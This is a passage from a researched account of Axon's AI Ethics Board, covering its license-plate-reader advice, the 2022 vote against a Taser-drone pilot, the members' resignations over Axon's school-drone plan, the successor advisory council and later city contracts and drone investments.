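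Flock was also Axon's partner on the plate-reading technology. The Board recommended an audit of Flock and proposed that the Policing Project conduct it, and the audit was under way in early 2021. The center knew the subject well, but the Board was recommending its own staff, and a center Axon had paid would be judging Axon's business partner.

### The rest of the 2020 report

The Board described its work on Fleet 3 in its 2020 end-of-year report. The Board also reviewed several products from Axon's Sprint for Justice campaign. The campaign's features included software that ranks body-camera videos for supervisors by keywords such as offensive language, according to Police Magazine's *Axon Rolls Out New Hardware and Software Features* (2020).

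Board members had serious reservations about one of the campaign's products, Social Media and Webpage Evidence. It let the public capture social media posts and web pages and send them to police through Axon Citizen, the evidence service that civil rights groups had asked the Board to review in 2018. Members worried about privacy, over-policing and fake videos. They also asked how the tool would protect people who sent in evidence of police misconduct.

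Axon responded by disconnecting the tool from Axon Citizen, according to the center's announcement. The Policing Project writes in its overview of the report that Axon "discontinued" the tool. These accounts may differ, because a disconnected tool could still be available to police. In either case, Axon stopped the use that worried the Board, which makes this one of the clearest cases in which the Board changed a product.

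The Board also urged Axon to treat communities, rather than police agencies, as its real customers. Axon responded by making the framework part of its product development and creating a Community Coalition to work with its product teams. Regina Holloway, whom Axon had hired from the Policing Project, led the coalition. It let community leaders comment on products, but police agencies still bought them.

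In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), members who resigned that year listed the coalition, which they called the Community Advisory Coalition, among the Board's achievements. They also credited the Board with Axon's withdrawal of the social media tool and its support for legislation on plate readers, though they named no bill. They said Axon had rejected their advice "on some prior occasions" but gave no examples. Fleet 3 appears to be one of those occasions, since "nearly all" implies that Axon rejected at least one recommendation.

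### Denver, 2026

In Denver, opponents of a contract with Axon used the Board's work against the company. The city was replacing Flock, which had reportedly shared Denver's data with other cities and immigration enforcement, according to Denver7's *Denver approves contract with Axon*. Mayor Mike Johnston chose Axon, which already supplied the city's police with other equipment.

In March 2026, five members of the Denver Surveillance Task Force and more than 30 community organizations urged the city council to vote no. In their letter, the task force members quoted the Board's warning about a race to the bottom and its first recommendation, on democratic process. They objected that the task force had received the contract only on 19 March, before it could finish drafting rules for the council to consider. They also noted that nine of the Board's twelve members had resigned in 2022 and that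 the technology Denver was buying could stream live video, too. But they described the resignations as a protest against surveillance and didn't mention the Taser-equipped drones that had prompted them.

The council postponed its vote, then approved the contract by 7 to 6 on 31 March. The one-year contract costs $150,000 and covers 50 cameras, according to The Denver Gazette's *Denver Council narrowly approves deal with Axon* (2026). Flock had installed more than twice as many cameras. Elected officials debated the purchase in public, as the Board wanted, but approved it before the city had rules for using the cameras.

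Axon has since won business from Flock elsewhere. Heath (2026), in *Flock is out in Reno*, reported that Reno's council voted 5 to 2 in October for an eight-year, $21.8 million agreement that includes plate readers. Fresno also approved a switch from Flock to Axon, according to Morano (2026), in *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*. *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program* (Rainey, 2026) reported that the Los Angeles council voted 9 to 6 on 27 October to veto a pilot of Axon's readers, one vote short of the ten needed, so the pilot went ahead. Opponents did stop an Axon contract in Fitchburg, Wisconsin, in November, when supporters fell short of the required two-thirds majority, according to The Madison Focal's *Fitchburg Council Halts Axon License Plate Reader Contract Over Privacy, Equity Concerns* (2026).

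## Taser-equipped drones and the resignations of 2022

The Board set conditions for Axon's license plate reader but did not oppose it. Members also drew up conditions for a Taser that police could fire from a drone, but then voted against it.

Axon told the Board in 2021 that it planned to develop Project ION, a Taser module that could attach to drones and robots. In 2016, Dallas police had put explosives on a bomb-disposal robot and killed a gunman suspected of killing five officers, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*. ION might give officers a less deadly option in a standoff like that one.

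The review took more than a year. Several members immediately ruled out some uses, including crowd control at protests and border patrol. With Axon's agreement, the Board considered only the use it found most persuasive, replacing gunfire when an armed person is too dangerous to approach. Friedman and colleagues explain that Taser 7 cartridges reach 25 feet at most, and that officers usually have to stand closer to hit reliably. Police trainers often say that an average person can sprint 21 feet in 1.5 seconds. An officer facing an armed person may therefore reach for a gun, whereas a drone could carry the Taser close without endangering anyone else.

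### The pilot the Board designed

Members did not want to debate armed drones in the abstract, so they worked in two stages. They first designed a pilot program with every safeguard they thought necessary, and then voted on whether Axon should go ahead with it. A no vote would mean rejecting the safest version they could devise. The main safeguards were:

- **Human control.** A person would decide on every shot. Operators could not give the drone a standing instruction, such as to fire at anyone holding a gun, and Axon would never fit it with a lethal weapon.
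- **A firing lock-out.** The Taser would not fire until a supervisor confirmed that the shot complied with the agency's policy, for instance that the person really was armed.
- **Legislative approval.** Police would need authorization from lawmakers and an internal policy banning every use it did not expressly permit. One member thought the internal policy was enough.
- **Officers on the scene.** Operators would have to be there and, unless it endangered them, see both the drone and the person before firing.
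- **Public review.** The drone would film each incident from start to finish. The agency would investigate every use and publish a report, and the public would eventually see the footage.
- **Power to disable.** Axon would vet its customers and cut off any that misused the device. One way to do this was to sell ION as a service.

The lock-out could delay ION in the most urgent cases, because an armed person may act before a supervisor has checked the video. The Board also did not settle when an operator may fire. US courts judge police force partly from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene, who may reasonably fear for their life. A drone operator is usually in less danger, so that standard may allow too much force. Members agreed only that the question needed more study, and that operators should first try to calm the situation unless the person posed an imminent threat.

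### Do Tasers replace guns?

The case for ION assumed that officers would use it instead of a gun, and not in situations where they would otherwise have talked or waited. Jennifer Doleac and Maya Mikdash wrote the research review that Axon funded, and only three of the studies they found could say anything about cause and effect:

- In Chicago, police used force 10 percent more often overall after they got Tasers, and they did not use their guns any less. Use of force fell after Axon changed its training materials in 2012.
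- In England and Wales, officers used force 23 percent more often on shifts that included Taser-equipped officers. The researchers did not choose at random which officers carried Tasers, however, and more aggressive officers may have signed up for the training first.
- In Las Vegas, officers in a training exercise used Tasers in place of intermediate and more serious force. But nobody was in real danger, and they might have acted differently on the street.

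The Chicago study raises the most doubt about ION because it examined real police work and found no drop in gun use. But it doesn't settle the question, because a hand-held Taser is little use at the distances where ION was supposed to help, and none of the three studies involved a drone. The version of the review that Friedman and colleagues cite dates from December 2022, seven months after the vote, so members may have voted without its final findings.

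### The vote

In May 2022 the Board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot, even assuming that Axon would adopt every safeguard. Friedman, who chaired the meeting, told The Record it was "easily our most fraught ever". Members from policing described shootings in their own departments in which a device like ION might have saved a life.

The four members who voted yes thought ION could significantly reduce the number of people US police shoot and kill, which is more than 1,000 a year. They believed the safeguards made a trial in a few cities acceptable, and some of them considered the requirement of democratic approval particularly important.

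The eight who voted no also took seriously the chance to save lives, but they doubted that the safeguards would work in practice. Agencies often fail to enforce their policies, and officers already used Tasers in ways the rules forbid. Max Isaacs, a Policing Project attorney who worked on the review, told The Record that the center had found such cases involving schoolchildren, elderly people and people in handcuffs. Officers also rarely pay damages for these abuses, because qualified immunity blocks civil suits unless an officer violated clearly established law, and employers almost always cover the cost when officers lose.

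The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, and their quality varies widely. The Board had designed its pilot for an ideal agency, but a successful pilot would probably lead to sales to many others. Even an agency that Axon had vetted could later hire bad officers. One study found that in an average year, Florida agencies employed just under 1,100 officers whom another agency had fired.

The Board also discussed the danger that someone watching a screen might find it easier to use force. Friedman said the controls felt too much like "a gaming platform". Some members thought spending on new weapons would crowd out alternatives to police, such as other responders for people in a mental health crisis. The case for ION was also weaker abroad, since police killed only 11 people in Germany and three in England and Wales in the latest year for which the Board had data.

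Members disagreed about whether Axon would set a high standard for the industry or prompt competitors to sell armed drones with fewer controls. The hope of raising standards had counted in favor of Axon's plate reader, but with Taser drones Axon might be creating the market.

The majority and minority differed mainly over how far they could trust the police. A strong argument for the minority's position is that a small trial could have shown whether the safeguards worked. But the majority worried most about how weaker agencies would use the device once Axon sold it widely, which a trial could not have shown.

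### Drones for schools

On 2 June, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced a much larger plan. Axon (2022) said it had "formally begun development" of Taser drones to stop mass shootings like the recent ones at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, where a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers. The members had only just begun their report on the vote and had not yet explained their reasons to Axon.

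The plan had three parts. Schools would be able to share their camera feeds with police through software from Fusus, an Axon partner. Police would train for shootings in virtual reality. The third part was the drones, which Barrett (2022) describes in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*. After a teacher pressed a panic button, a remote pilot would fly a drone out of a ceiling case resembling a smoke detector. The drone would have a loudspeaker and up to four Taser darts, and if the darts failed, the pilot could ram it into the attacker. Axon wanted to stop attackers within 60 seconds. It aimed to have a working prototype in 2023 and the full system in 2024.

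Smith had promoted the idea since at least 2019, in the book *The End of Killing*. He argued that the only workable response to a mass shooter was another person with a gun, and that a remote-controlled Taser would be safer and more humane. He compared the drones to fire sprinklers, noting that fires killed 3,500 people in the United States in 2020 and guns killed 45,222. But the second figure covers all gun deaths, and drones in public buildings could not have prevented most of them. Balsamo (2022) reported in *Company halts plans for Taser drone* that Smith was also "catastrophically disappointed" that police in Uvalde had waited more than an hour to confront the gunman.

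The plan addressed a real problem, since a remote pilot would not face the danger that kept those officers in the hallway. But the Uvalde gunman was in a classroom, and a drone elsewhere in the building might not have reached him. Friedman said that when members raised the problem of closed doors, Axon proposed cutting holes in the doors. Mass shooters also often wear body armor, which Tasers cannot penetrate. Board member Mecole McBride (Mecole Jordan-McBride in The Record) found the idea "fanciful". Every school in the country would need drones, because nobody can know which one a gunman will attack.

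The cameras also worried members. Friedman and colleagues cite research finding that surveillance does not necessarily make students safer, and that schools often use it to punish minor misbehavior. Black students are four times as likely to attend a high-surveillance school.

### The pause and the resignations

In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, Friedman said he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the Board. After the announcement, EFF urged critics to question Smith at a session on Reddit. On Sunday 5 June, Smith announced that Axon was pausing the project. His statement mentioned members leaving, so he evidently knew about the resignations before nine members published them the next day. Friedman and colleagues describe the pause as a response to the resignations.

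The nine signatories were Friedman, McBride, Wael Abd-Almageed, Miles Brundage, Ryan Calo, Danielle Citron, Rebekah Delsol, Chris Harris and Jennifer Lynch. Accounts from the time that describe a board of 13 include Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) and the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022). The members' later report puts the number at 12, which matches the number of votes.

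The members knew Axon might reject their advice on the police pilot and had prepared controls in case it did. But they had not expected drones in schools and public places, linked to the constant surveillance they had warned Axon against for years. According to the Policing Project, they wrote that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". The resignations were about more than losing a vote, since McBride had voted for the pilot and also resigned.

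Smith said it was "unfortunate" that members had left "before we heard or had a chance to address their technical questions". This complaint is weak because Axon could have waited to hear the questions. Friedman asked what the emergency was, since Axon needed a couple of years to build anything, even by its own best estimate. Smith conceded that passion had led the company "to move quickly". He also called Taser drones in schools "an idea, not a product" and said the dates were not a launch timeline. But three days earlier, Axon had announced formal development and said the full system would be ready in 2024.

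### Did Axon break its promise to consult?

The resigning members said that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them. In the first operating principle, as the Axon AI Ethics Board published it in 2019, Axon promised to let the Board discuss the pros and cons of a risky technology "when considering" it, and to discuss new products "before launching" them.

Axon has a good defense on the second promise. It had not launched anything, and the principle does not mention announcements. The company had also discussed ION with the Board for a year and told members about the school plan shortly before announcing it. In the announcement, Axon disclosed that most of the Board had opposed the police pilot and said it had asked members to re-engage and consider giving further advice.

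Axon's conduct is harder to defend under the first promise. Axon probably broke it, though the loose wording leaves some room for argument. By 2 June the company had moved from considering the school drones to formally developing them. Board members had discussed schools only briefly and had never evaluated the idea. Axon had agreed to limit the Board's earlier study of the technology to one police use, and the school plan added children and far more surveillance, though Axon could argue that it was just another use of the same technology. The company gave the Board short notice of a decision it had already made, which hardly left members an opportunity to discuss the pros and cons.

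### The members' report and the case for laws

The Board disbanded soon after the resignations. The Policing Project gave up its staffing role but kept working with the former members to publish their findings. The report on ION came out on 24 January 2023, the same week as TaserCon, an Axon conference in Las Vegas where Smith announced partnerships with several drone companies.

Readers can follow the members' reasoning in detail, but because of the non-disclosure agreements they cannot compare the safeguards with the device Axon was designing.

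Two people involved in the review concluded that ethics boards are not enough on their own. Isaacs told The Markup that relying on companies to set up boards to deal with the harms of their own products was "very problematic". He also wanted companies to prove the benefits they claim through independent tests. Calo said that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop". In the Policing Project's (2023) announcement of the report, he argued that residents, not companies or police, should decide what robots may do in their communities.

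The events of June 2022 support this view. Members could do little except object and resign, and Axon's pause was voluntary. A law could stop the project for good and would bind Axon's competitors too. But the majority had opposed the pilot partly because existing law often fails to hold officers to account, so any new law would also need effective enforcement.

### The Ethics and Equity Advisory Council

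Axon announced a new advisory body, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council (EEAC), in September 2022. Axon calls it independent, but The Markup reported that one of the company's executive vice presidents leads it. Friedman, who had chaired the old Board, came from outside the company.

Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* says the council reviews "a limited number of early stage products per year". The Board did not review everything either, but its members could raise subjects that Axon had not asked about. It is unclear whether the council can do the same.

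Axon's page lists 15 members, eight in the United States and seven in the United Kingdom. Jeff Taylor and Devon Simmons have both been in prison and now campaign for reform, and Bertha Purnell became a community advocate after her son was shot dead. This membership is much closer to what civil rights groups asked for in 2018. Of the 15, only Giles Herdale had also served on the Board.

The council has been less open than the Board, which wrote its own reports and included its criticism of Axon in them. In September 2023 The Markup found no public reports or operating principles for the council on Axon's website, and the Board's reports seemed to have disappeared. Axon later published a year-end report on the council's work in 2023. The next year it expanded this into a Responsible Innovation Report, which also covers Axon's Community Impact Team.

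The council may still have some influence over products. Axon (2025) credits it with helping to shape Draft One, which uses AI to write first drafts of police reports. By default, Axon limits the tool's use in serious cases such as felonies. In 2024, the company also assigned council members to particular product teams to give advice early in development. This could give them more say over design details than the Board had, but the only account of their influence comes from Axon. The company cited the council's advice when it joined the EU's AI Pact in May 2025 and again during the Edmonton face recognition trial that December.

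### Armed drones since 2022

Axon kept working on Taser drones but did not tell The Markup whether the council was advising it on them. In 2023 the Jubitz Family Foundation, an Oregon group that promotes nonviolence, asked Axon's shareholders to vote to end the project. It argued that Smith had announced the drones without meaningful advice from the Board, the Community Advisory Coalition or Axon's own vice president of community impact. The foundation also objected that Smith had not committed to following the new council's advice.

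Axon replied that, based on The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings, police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57 percent of cases. It estimated that a better hand-held Taser with a longer range might prevent about 40 percent of the deaths, and the two together up to 72 percent. By these figures, drones would add 32 percentage points to what the hand-held Taser could achieve alone. The estimates are hard to check because Axon did not share its analysis with The Markup. A drone helps only if it arrives in time and officers choose it over a gun, and the Chicago study gives some reason to doubt that they would choose it.

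In July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which can distract people with a noise as loud as a semiautomatic rifle. That September, an Axon spokesperson said the company had no Taser drone for sale but was still exploring the idea, and that interest was highest in areas of public safety where such a drone could save the lives of officers and the public. This suggests that Axon was moving away from schools and back toward the police use that the Board had rejected.

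In November 2026, Axon announced a $1.2 billion investment in the drone maker Skydio that will make Axon the exclusive distributor of Skydio's public safety drones in the United States and Canada, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026). The two companies sell a "drone as first responder" system, in which a drone flies to an emergency, often before officers arrive. Axon says agencies using it have cut response times to priority calls by up to 65 percent, according to Roebuck's *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police* (2026). In 2022, Board members worried that arming police drones would turn the public against unarmed ones as well. Axon would now lose much more from such a backlash because it has since invested far more in drones.
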